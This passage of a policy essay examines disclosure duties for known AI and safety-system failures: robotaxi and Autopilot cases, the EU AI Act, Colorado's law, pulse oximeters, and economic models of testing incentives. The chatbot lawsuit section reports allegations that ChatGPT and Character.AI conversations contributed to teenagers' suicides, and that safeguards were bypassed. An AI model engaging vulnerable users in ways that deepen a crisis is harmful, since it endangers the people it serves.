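- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Pedestrians fail the second and third conditions almost by definition. The carmaker meets both, and so do most drivers, now that a carmaker can send a message to the dashboard. Section 11 is more lenient about repairs: a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall, or if the seller has started one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. A maker could therefore owe a warning about a weakness in an old detector without owing the fix, even though it can send the fix over the same connection as the warning. This rule makes sense for a machine that a mechanic has to visit, but it makes less sense for software.

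Under federal vehicle law, a manufacturer that decides a defect relates to safety must notify NHTSA within days and repair the vehicles for free. The agency can also punish a company that should have decided sooner. General Motors paid $35 million in 2014 for its delay in reporting faulty ignition switches.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

The recall of Waymo's robotaxis in December 2025 shows how these duties work when one company writes the software and owns every car. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long included a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights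 were still flashing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August software reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case of a car passing a stopped school bus because of the fault |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause and write a fix |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release the fix early |
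| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the cars in stages |
| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving at school times |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files its recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo took eight weeks from the first known case to the last update, which is quick for the car industry. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions, though one incident could easily have been worse. A car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

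Waymo filed the recall report more than three weeks after the last car had received the fix. It owned all the cars, so it had no other owners to notify. School districts and bus drivers could have used the information in October, when the engineers understood the fault and the cars were still passing buses, but the recall rules don't require a company to tell them.

Waymo wrote to Austin's school district on 5 November about software updates. The district counted five violations after that date, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. Anyone who announces a fix that goes out in stages should also give the date when the last car will have it.

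The district wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., about eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours (Community Impact, 2025). On 24 November Topka (2025), who ran NHTSA's defects office, sent an email headed *School Bus Follow Up Austin* asking whether Waymo would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but not to the suspension. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

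After the fix, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's comparison with human drivers therefore isn't absurd. But the recall's software update fixed only one cause of the danger, and it could not prevent a remote worker from giving a wrong answer.

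In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

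### Lawsuits over software and chatbots

*Benavides v. Tesla* tested a written warning against a bystander's claim. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were next to a parked car. The Tesla killed her and badly injured him.

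Tesla argued that it had warned McGee. The owner's manual described Autopilot's limits, and on-screen messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, according to the legal study site Quimbee. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the failure-to-warn claim go to trial, partly because a driver might struggle to find the risks in a manual on a touchscreen, Stempel (2025) reported. McGee admitted that he hadn't been driving safely, but testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. His testimony is useful evidence on causation because it suggests that a clearer warning might have changed what he did.

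The jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first of these cases with a victim outside the car, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A careless driver may be solely to blame for his own injuries, but his carelessness doesn't count against a woman at the side of the road. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla had to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, after turning down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). The jury heard claims about both Autopilot's design and its warnings, so the size of the award doesn't show how much the warnings mattered.

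Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). They argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation. Tesla owes $43 million in compensation under the verdict, so the limit would be $129 million.

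Chatbot cases first raise the question of whether software that produces text is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case continue, including the failure-to-warn claim. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what a proper warning would have been.

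The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, made a similar claim in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco that August. They alleged that OpenAI had failed to warn of the danger ChatGPT posed to vulnerable users. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safety measures.

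If that count is right, it helps OpenAI argue that he would not have heeded another warning. But it also weakens the company's defense of its design, because a hundred repetitions of the same advice were plenty of evidence that the advice wasn't working, and the system could have ended the conversation or alerted someone. A parent is much better able to act on a warning than a teenager in crisis, but only if the warning reaches the parent. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued.

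## Disclosure rules that apply to AI systems

A statute can set a company's duty to disclose before anyone gets hurt, whereas a lawsuit settles it only afterward. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written several such statutes with AI in mind, but as of early December 2026, none would require the fictional company to report that its detector missed four of twenty wheelchair users. The EU's duties haven't started, Colorado repealed its version, and the rules for cars mostly concern crashes and standard tests.

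### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the providers of high-risk systems, roughly the companies that develop them. A system can be high-risk because it does one of the tasks listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, or because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval under the laws listed in Annex I.

The provider must give deployers instructions, and *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists what they must contain. They must include, "when appropriate", the system's performance on "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom it is meant to be used. This wording fits bystanders, because a pedestrian detector is used on pedestrians even though they aren't its users.

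The Act doesn't define "when appropriate", and the provider makes the first judgement. A company could argue that a result from twenty people is too weak to include. Two neighbouring clauses leave it less room. The instructions must cover any "known and foreseeable" circumstances that may affect accuracy, and any "known or foreseeable" circumstance that may lead to risks to health and safety. A wheelchair in front of the car is arguably both. (Read literally, the "and" would excuse a provider that knew of a problem nobody could have foreseen, which is surely not what the drafters meant.)

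The European Commission's *Article 15* is weaker. It requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics used, but doesn't mention subgroups. On its own, it would let the fictional company declare only an overall miss rate of 5.15%.

Providers must also keep a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to include the degree of accuracy for specific groups and all test reports, dated and signed. The accuracy requirement isn't qualified by "when appropriate" here, although the whole list applies only "as applicable" to the system. The engineer's table would therefore belong in the file even if the company left it out of the instructions. But the file is for regulators and the bodies that certify products, so a deployer might never see it.

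Article 20 of the EU AI Act covers what a provider learns after the sale. A provider with "reason to consider" that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. A provider that "becomes aware" that its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

"Reason to consider" seems to include constructive knowledge, so a provider could breach that duty without noticing the problem. "Becomes aware" seems to require actual knowledge, so a provider that never tested its system on wheelchair users would have nothing to tell the authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days for either duty. Since the provider must investigate and inform immediately, it probably can't finish investigating before it tells anyone. Article 20 doesn't settle whether four misses among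 twenty people amount to awareness of a risk.

### The 2026 delay

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

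Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could buy a diagnostic model in July 2028 and use it for years without the AI Act ever requiring its maker to report results by subgroup. The regulation does not make clear whether retraining a model on more varied images counts as a significant change. If it does, developers who retrain a model to repair a gap will take on paperwork they could have avoided by leaving the gap alone.

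The amendment gave developers one useful permission straight away. The new Article 4a, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets them process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could help with the missing labels that limited many of the pedestrian studies. Developers must show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Deletion is awkward for a detector that its maker keeps updating, because an update could bring the gap back when the labels no longer exist.

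Article 4a creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk. In December 2026, a developer is therefore allowed to test for gaps, but the Act's duties to document them won't apply for at least another year.

### Why most of the Act skips cars

The delay hardly matters to the fictional company, because most of the Act will never apply directly to its detector. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* divides product laws into two sections. Medical devices, toys and lifts are in Section A, and the Act's requirements will apply to them, though the Commission may limit some requirements where existing product law protects people equally well. Motor vehicles are in Section B, along with trains and aircraft. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and Articles 13, 15 and 20 aren't among them.

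Under the European Union's vehicle-safety regulation, the Commission must take some of the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes technical rules for automated vehicles. These include Articles 13 and 15 but not the duty to notify in Article 20. The same regulation requires ordinary cars to have emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, but its article on emergency braking doesn't mention the AI Act. Wheelchair users can't rely on any duty the AI Act places on the carmaker, though the Commission may one day write a suitable test.

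The amended Act contains a rule that would suit the detector company well. When another business turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that business about "known limitations and failure modes". The rule sets no minimum number of people and no standard of proof. But a provider can avoid it by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

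### Europe's new liability law

Cars come under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its developer as a manufacturer. The American judge in the Character.AI case had to decide for herself whether software was a product. Under the directive, information is not a product, and EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* gives e-books and media files as examples of excluded content. A chatbot company could still argue that its answers are information, so Europe may have much the same dispute.

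A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court must consider, among other things, the specific needs of the group of users for whom the maker intended the product. That would help a patient harmed by a diagnostic model that fails on similar patients, but it helps a pedestrian less, because the pedestrian isn't using the car. The court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which applies to emergency braking. Any injured person can claim, including a bystander.

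The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, including hidden test results, once an injured person has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible. The order must stay within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A wheelchair user hit by one of the fictional cars could obtain the engineer's table this way, without knowing beforehand that anyone had run the test.

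A maker is also liable if its product became defective because the maker failed to supply a software update needed for safety. This is stricter than the American rule on recalls, under which a maker may have a duty to warn about an old detector but not to fix it.

All this happens after an injury and benefits whoever brings the claim. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) reported that the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in February 2025. Claims involving AI will therefore have to rely on the general directive.

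### The reporting duty that Colorado repealed

Colorado came closest to requiring developers to report a known gap. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. A developer who discovered that its system had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and the businesses known to be using it. The Act wouldn't have covered the brakes in the fictional company's cars, which go on sale in about 90 days.

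That duty never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the old Act was due to begin. Critics had said the old Act's obligations would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). As of December 2026, the new law is not yet in force. It starts on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

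Colorado's replacement AI law gives consumers information and rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. It drops the developer's duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and every reference to algorithmic discrimination, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Removing those references also removed the duty to report such discrimination to the attorney general.

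Existing anti-discrimination laws still apply. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that courts will divide fault for a violation between developer and deployer according to their responsibility. But a rejected applicant must first suspect that the tool treated people like them worse, and the developer's own tests are often the best evidence of that. Consumers will know more often that an AI system helped make a decision, though they won't necessarily learn whether it works badly for their group.

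### American rules for cars

Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance that controls steering and speed together. The June 2025 version requires them to report serious crashes within five days. The order's definition of a vulnerable road user explicitly includes people travelling in wheelchairs.

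Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, a company would have to report a crash in which its driverless car hit a wheelchair user, but not how many wheelchair users its detector had missed in testing. It could comply fully for years without disclosing a 20% miss rate. The order generally doesn't cover systems that only brake in an emergency, because they aren't advanced enough to count. The recall law might still apply to the fictional carmaker, but only if the gap in detection amounts to a safety defect.

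NHTSA's emergency-braking standard, FMVSS 127, would set a minimum performance level rather than make anyone publish results. It would require all new light vehicles to pass track tests with an adult dummy and a child dummy. In the child test, the dummy runs out from behind parked cars. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a November amendment, corrected an error in the test for obstructed pedestrians.

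Including a child is progress, given how consistently detectors miss children. But the standard tests for a child only in daylight, and Li and colleagues found that detectors missed far more children at night. The standard also has no dummy in a wheelchair or in reflective clothing.

It is also uncertain when, or whether, carmakers will have to comply. The official deadline is 1 September 2029, but their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) said in April that litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure what form the rule would take.

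### Prison for hiding safety information in Britain

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has the harshest penalties of any rule in this section. Section 24 applies mainly to companies that have or are seeking authorisation to put self-driving vehicles on the road, or a licence to run them without a driver. They commit an offence if they give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fail to provide safety information that a regulation or official notice requires. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

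Information is relevant if it would affect "a reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. This test seems much better for bystanders than the one in Hawaii's consumer law, which depends on whether the information would affect a buyer's choice. An observer isn't buying anything and can give equal weight to everyone on the road.

A company might argue that no reasonable observer would care that its detector misses 5.15% of pedestrians instead of 5%. That argument is weak if the observer may also know that the detector misses one wheelchair user in five. But the section refers to the safety of the vehicle's journeys in general and doesn't mention subgroups, so a court would have to decide.

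The Act punishes an operator for staying silent only if it was asked for the information. An operator that volunteers its average miss rate while hiding a bad subgroup result risks misleading the government, but one that submits nothing on the subject and receives no request probably commits no offence. Whether an operator must disclose subgroup results therefore depends largely on whether the regulations and notices ask for them.

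A company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. That defence does not cover deliberately destroying or suppressing information to keep it out of a required answer, an offence that applies to "any person". A manager at a detector supplier who deleted an engineer's spreadsheet for that purpose could be guilty even though the supplier is not a regulated company.

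Section 24 wasn't in force when the Act became law, and the official edition still marks it as "prospective". The parts that took effect on 1 January 2026 cover other matters, including tampering with self-driving equipment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* (2026). The fictional car would probably fall outside the scheme anyway, because its emergency braking only assists a human driver.

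### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

The pulse oximeter is an example of what can go wrong when a regulator accepts an average measure of accuracy. The device clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen level in the blood. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and compares how much of each gets through, since blood rich in oxygen absorbs less of the red. It converts this ratio to an oxygen level using a curve that the maker calibrated on volunteers. Skin pigment also absorbs light, so a curve based mostly on light-skinned volunteers can be wrong for people with dark skin. Most pulse oximeters contain no AI, but a diagnostic model trained mostly on one group of patients can fail on others in the same way.

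In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings from hospital patients in Michigan with arterial blood tests. When the device read 92% to 96%, which looks acceptable, the true oxygen saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the tests on Black patients and 3.6% of those on white patients. A doctor relying on the device might have withheld oxygen from a patient who needed it. Researchers had reported poorer accuracy in Black patients as early as 1990.

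The FDA's guidance of 2013 recommended testing each new device on at least ten healthy people. At least two of them, or 15% if that was more, were to have dark skin. The usual measure of accuracy was the root-mean-square error, which averages the squared errors over all n readings:

error = √(Σ(reading − true level)² / n)

For the common fingertip type, the limit was 3 percentage points. Suppose that a device is off by 2 points on the 85% of readings that come from lighter-skinned people, and by 5 points on the other 15%. The overall error is

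√(0.85 × 2² + 0.15 × 5²) = 2.7

The device passes, although it would fail badly if the FDA looked only at the results for people with dark skin. Makers had to include people with dark skin in the test, but this achieved little because nobody required a separate score for them. Two such people would have been too few for a reliable score anyway.

In January 2025 the FDA proposed two sets of guidance. One would raise the minimum number of people in pulse oximeter accuracy studies to 150 and have makers compare accuracy across skin tones. The other, for medical devices that use AI, recommends that makers report performance by subgroup, such as age, sex and race, to the agency and on the label. FDA guidance isn't binding, but makers seeking approval have a strong reason to follow it, and doing so means producing the evidence before the device is sold rather than after someone is injured.

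A warning label about skin tone would also be unusually useful, because a doctor can see which patients it applies to and order a blood test.

### From model cards to system cards

Before most of these laws existed, AI researchers proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) that every released model come with a short document describing its intended uses and its results by subgroup, including combinations such as older women. The paper's sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, showed that the model's smile detections were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

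The largest AI developers now publish much longer documents, usually called system cards, which concentrate on dangerous capabilities and safeguards and include little on results by subgroup. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o (2024), a model that can hold spoken conversations, does report a test of whether it worked worse for people with different accents. The company used 27 English-speaking voices from a wide range of countries and found slightly lower scores than with its own synthetic voices, a difference it didn't consider significant. The test is sensible, but the published comparison pools the 27 voices, so it doesn't show how the model did with any particular accent.

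Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reported scores on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about age, disability, race and other social categories. BBQ measures whether a model relies on stereotypes about the people mentioned in a question, for example by assuming that the older of two people is the forgetful one. A model could get every question right and still give worse medical advice to people who write in broken English, so disclosing this kind of bias score can't replace disclosing error rates for different groups of users.

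Because the format is voluntary, developers can also choose which subgroups to report and drop tests that produce embarrassing results. Even so, the GPT-4o example shows that a company can publish a modest subgroup result with its caveats when no law requires it.

### The rules compared

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who learns | How fast | Subgroups named? | Status |
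|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Supplying a high-risk system | Deployers | With the system | Yes, "when appropriate" (Article 13) | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Supplying a high-risk system | Authorities and certifying bodies | File ready before sale | Yes | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Awareness of a risk, or reason to think the system breaks the Act | Authorities, distributors or deployers | Immediately | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
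| EU Product Liability Directive | A plausible claim for an injury | The claimant | When the court orders it | Users' needs help to define a defect | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Discovering likely discrimination | Attorney general and known deployers | 90 days | Yes, legally protected groups | Repealed before it began |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Automated influence on an important decision | Mainly consumers | Not tied to discovering a gap | No duty to report discrimination | From January 2027, unless delayed |
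| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | A crash | NHTSA | Five days if serious | Wheelchair users defined as road users, but no error rates | Since 2021, amended 2025 |
| FMVSS 127 | None, since it sets a pass mark | Nobody | Not applicable | Adult and child dummies | Due September 2029, but in doubt |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, section 24 | A false statement or an unanswered requirement | The government | As the requirement sets | No | Not in force |
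| FDA's 2025 draft guidance | An application to sell a device | The FDA, and users through the label | Before sale | Yes | Proposed in January 2025, not binding |

### How far American law can compel disclosure

An American lawmaker copying the EU's rules would have to consider the First Amendment, which protects companies against some orders to speak as well as orders to keep quiet. No court ruled on the Plavix makers' claim on this point, but other cases have set out the main test.

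In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the US Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim (in that case, preventing deception) and must not be unduly burdensome. For disclosures outside this category, the government must meet a much stricter standard.

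The Court applied the test strictly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court held that the clinics would probably succeed in their challenge, but added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible". A warning that a car's brakes may not respond to a wheelchair seems to belong with those, although no court has decided a case about AI error rates on these grounds.

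A mandatory safety warning can be unconstitutional if the science behind it is disputed. California wanted products containing the weedkiller glyphosate to carry a cancer warning because an international agency had classed it as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked the warning because it would have made companies convey one side of an unresolved debate. The ruling threatens laws that make companies announce a disputed gap, such as the one for skin tone, more than laws that make them report their own test counts.

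In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that X was likely to win its challenge to parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought this forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. A miss rate also depends on choices, such as which people count as a subgroup and how tall they must appear in the image. If the law fixed those choices, a company would have less reason to complain that it was publishing someone else's opinion, and readers could compare companies' figures.

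## Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

A company that must disclose the failures it knows about can escape the duty by not testing for them. Critics therefore argue that disclosure duties could leave the public knowing less than before. The doctrine of constructive knowledge, which treats a company as knowing what it should have known, partly closes this loophole, but usually only after an injury and a lawsuit.

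### What a test is worth to the company

Suppose that a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a serious gap. Fixing the gap would save the company $20 million in expected liability, after paying for the repair, but telling customers about it would cost $30 million in sales. If the company may stay silent, the test is worth

0.2 × 20 − 1 = $3 million

so the company tests, and repairs any gap it finds without telling anyone. If it has to disclose the gap, the test is worth

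0.2 × (20 − 30) − 1 = −$3 million

so it doesn't test, and any gap stays in the cars. Pedestrians are worse off than they were without the duty.

Lawmakers could require the test, or they could penalise a company whose product is found to have a serious gap that it never tested for. If every such gap eventually came to light, skipping the test would cost the company 20% of the penalty on average, so the penalty would have to exceed $15 million to outweigh the $3 million saved. If only half came to light, the penalty would have to exceed $30 million. The share could be far lower than half for gaps affecting wheelchair users, because crash records often don't identify them.

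A cheaper solution is to exempt gaps that the company repairs before the product goes on sale. The $30 million loss arises partly because the company has to announce a gap that it is about to repair. With the exemption, the test would be worth $3 million again. Some repairs would take too long, but the test would still pay if the company could repair more than half of the gaps in time. The public would lose little, since the faulty version would never be on the road.

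### What buyers make of silence

The calculation assumes that buyers will pay as much for an untested detector as for one that has passed the test. Economists have studied what happens when buyers are more suspicious.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that, assuming testing is free, a seller will decline to test only if disclosure is mandatory. When sellers may stay silent, buyers infer that a silent seller probably tested and didn't like the result, so sellers do better by testing and publishing. When disclosure is mandatory, a law-abiding seller stays silent only if it hasn't tested. Buyers therefore treat its product as average, and the seller can safely skip testing.

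The assumption that testing is free is a poor fit for a study that needs 200 wheelchair users. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, treated information as costly to acquire and came close to the opposite conclusion. He found that sellers who may hide bad results test too much, and that mandatory disclosure is better. These sellers can gain from any test, because a good result raises the price and they can hide a bad one. But part of that gain is just money transferred from the buyer and makes nobody safer, so some of the testing that a duty discourages was wasteful.

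Shavell assumed that before any test, buyers know as much about the product as the seller does. Under this assumption, the objection fails in the worked example too. Suppose buyers know that one detector in five has a serious gap, and mark down an untested one by a fifth of $30 million, or $6 million. A company that skips the test then loses $6 million in sales, while one that tests expects to lose $3 million overall. Testing leaves the company $3 million better off even with the duty, because staying ignorant no longer avoids the sales loss. If only some buyers are this careful, the company will still test as long as they account for more than half of its sales.

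Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, make the most careful version of the objection. In their model, each firm sells a different product and can pay to learn how much harm it causes, at a cost that varies by firm. Buyers know the range of possible harms but can't see which firms have tested. The model initially assumes that no firm is liable for injuries.

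When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that has tested publishes the result only if its product is safer than buyers assume a silent firm's product to be. Buyers take this into account. The harm A that they expect from a silent firm satisfies

A = q × (average harm of all products) + (1 − q) × (average harm of products worse than A)

where q is the share of silent firms that haven't tested. Suppose the expected harm per unit is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and half of all firms have tested. A then comes to about $59. A firm that finds $80 of harm keeps quiet, and buyers underestimate the danger by $21 because they can't distinguish it from firms that don't know. If 90% of firms have tested, A rises to $76, and silence protects only the worst quarter or so. A right to stay silent is therefore most harmful while testing is still rare, as it appears to be for wheelchair users.

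Polinsky and Shavell find that firms always have more to gain from testing when disclosure is voluntary. A firm that tests can hide a bad result, and one that hasn't tested suffers because it is suspected of hiding one. They conclude, however, that either rule could be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of what firms know but gives them less reason to find out more.

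In their model, firms publish only good results, so the extra testing helps only when the results are good. That makes it a weak argument for letting a detector company keep quiet about a gap. But the model leaves out repairs. A real company that tests in secret may fix what it finds, as in the worked example, and this is the better reason to worry about discouraging tests.

Liability also changes the result. Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules are equivalent if firms must pay for every injury regardless of fault, because buyers then expect full compensation and don't care how risky the product is. Car buyers may also care little about failures in pedestrian detection, because they aren't the people the car fails to see. An announcement about wheelchair users might therefore cost the company far less than $30 million in sales. If it cost less than $15 million, the company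 in the example would test despite the duty. But buyers who don't care also put no pressure on the company to fix the gap.

### Companies that already suspect a problem

The engineer's company already has a worrying result, so these models don't describe its position. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) study sellers who know more than buyers even before investigating. Their example is a homeowner who suspects that water under the house is damaging the foundations and could hire a surveyor to check. If she must disclose the surveyor's report, she may prefer to sell without one and let buyers assume the house is average.

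The same thing can happen with detectors. Suppose buyers still mark down every untested detector by $6 million, but companies differ in how likely they think a serious gap is. The table compares what each company would gain from testing under a duty to disclose with what the test is worth if sales are ignored.

| Company's own estimate of the chance of a gap | Liability saved, minus the test | Company's gain from testing | Does it test? |
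|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$0.6 million | $4.8 million | Yes |
| 20% | $3 million | $3 million | Yes |
| 60% | $11 million | −$1 million | No |

The company with the least reason for concern pays for a test that isn't worth its cost so that it can advertise a clean result, while the company with the most reason for concern doesn't test. Buyers might eventually notice this and discount untested products more steeply, but Bar-Gill and Porat point out that sellers who suspect a problem can pass for sellers whose testing costs are unusually high.

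In their basic model, mandatory disclosure still does better than voluntary disclosure despite these distortions. But voluntary disclosure can do better if the seller can invest in the product before selling it, because a right to silence then leads to more repairs. The detector company, with three months to go, can still make that investment.

Bar-Gill and Porat also propose a compromise, in which the seller must disclose what it knows, but only after the contract is signed. The buyer can then deal with any problem, and the seller has less to fear from looking for one. This would be a bad rule for cars sold to the public, because someone could be hit between the sale and the disclosure. It makes more sense between the detector company and the carmaker, which could sign their contract long before the first car is on the road. As Bar-Gill and Porat acknowledge, the law would have to stop the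 carmaker from cancelling after the disclosure, and a carmaker might reasonably object to being held to a contract for a poor detector.

All of this depends on buyers knowing what to ask. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) finds that a firm is less likely to disclose a harmful side effect when more of its customers are unaware that it could exist. A carmaker's engineers know that detectors can fail on unusual pedestrians and can insist on seeing test results, but most drivers have probably never thought about it. Market pressure should therefore work better on the detector company than on the carmaker.

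Heavier damages for silence can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must compensate buyers if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of being caught, makes the seller disclose less often. A likely reason is that buyers will pay more for an asset with an undisclosed problem if they expect compensation later. The result probably doesn't extend to fines paid to the state, or to compensation for injured pedestrians, who never agreed to a price.

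### What happened to drug trials

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of most clinical trials to publish their results. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared companies that the law affected more with those it affected less, before and after the change. It found that the more affected companies suspended more drug projects already under way and started fewer new ones.

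This is weaker support for the objection than it first appears. According to Hsu and colleagues, the main cause seems to have been that companies learned from their rivals' failures and gave up on similar drugs, particularly when money was short. Abandoning a drug because a competitor has shown that it doesn't work is a benefit of disclosure, even though it means fewer trials. The effect also may not be general. After the reporting rules tightened in 2017, companies seem to have started more trials for the conditions where disclosure had been poor.

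Many sponsors broke the 2017 reporting rules. A study in *The Lancet*, summarised by Medical Xpress (2020), found that they had reported only 41% of trial results on time and had reported no results for one trial in three. Universities, hospitals and government bodies were much worse at reporting than companies, which suggests that neglect mattered more than commercial secrecy.

Commercial secrecy does play a part, however. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) found that companies in more competitive markets were less likely to disclose. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the study covered more than 147,000 trials, and companies with a rival working on the same condition were more likely to file results late or never. These companies ran the trials and then delayed or withheld the results, whereas the objection implies that they wouldn't have run them.

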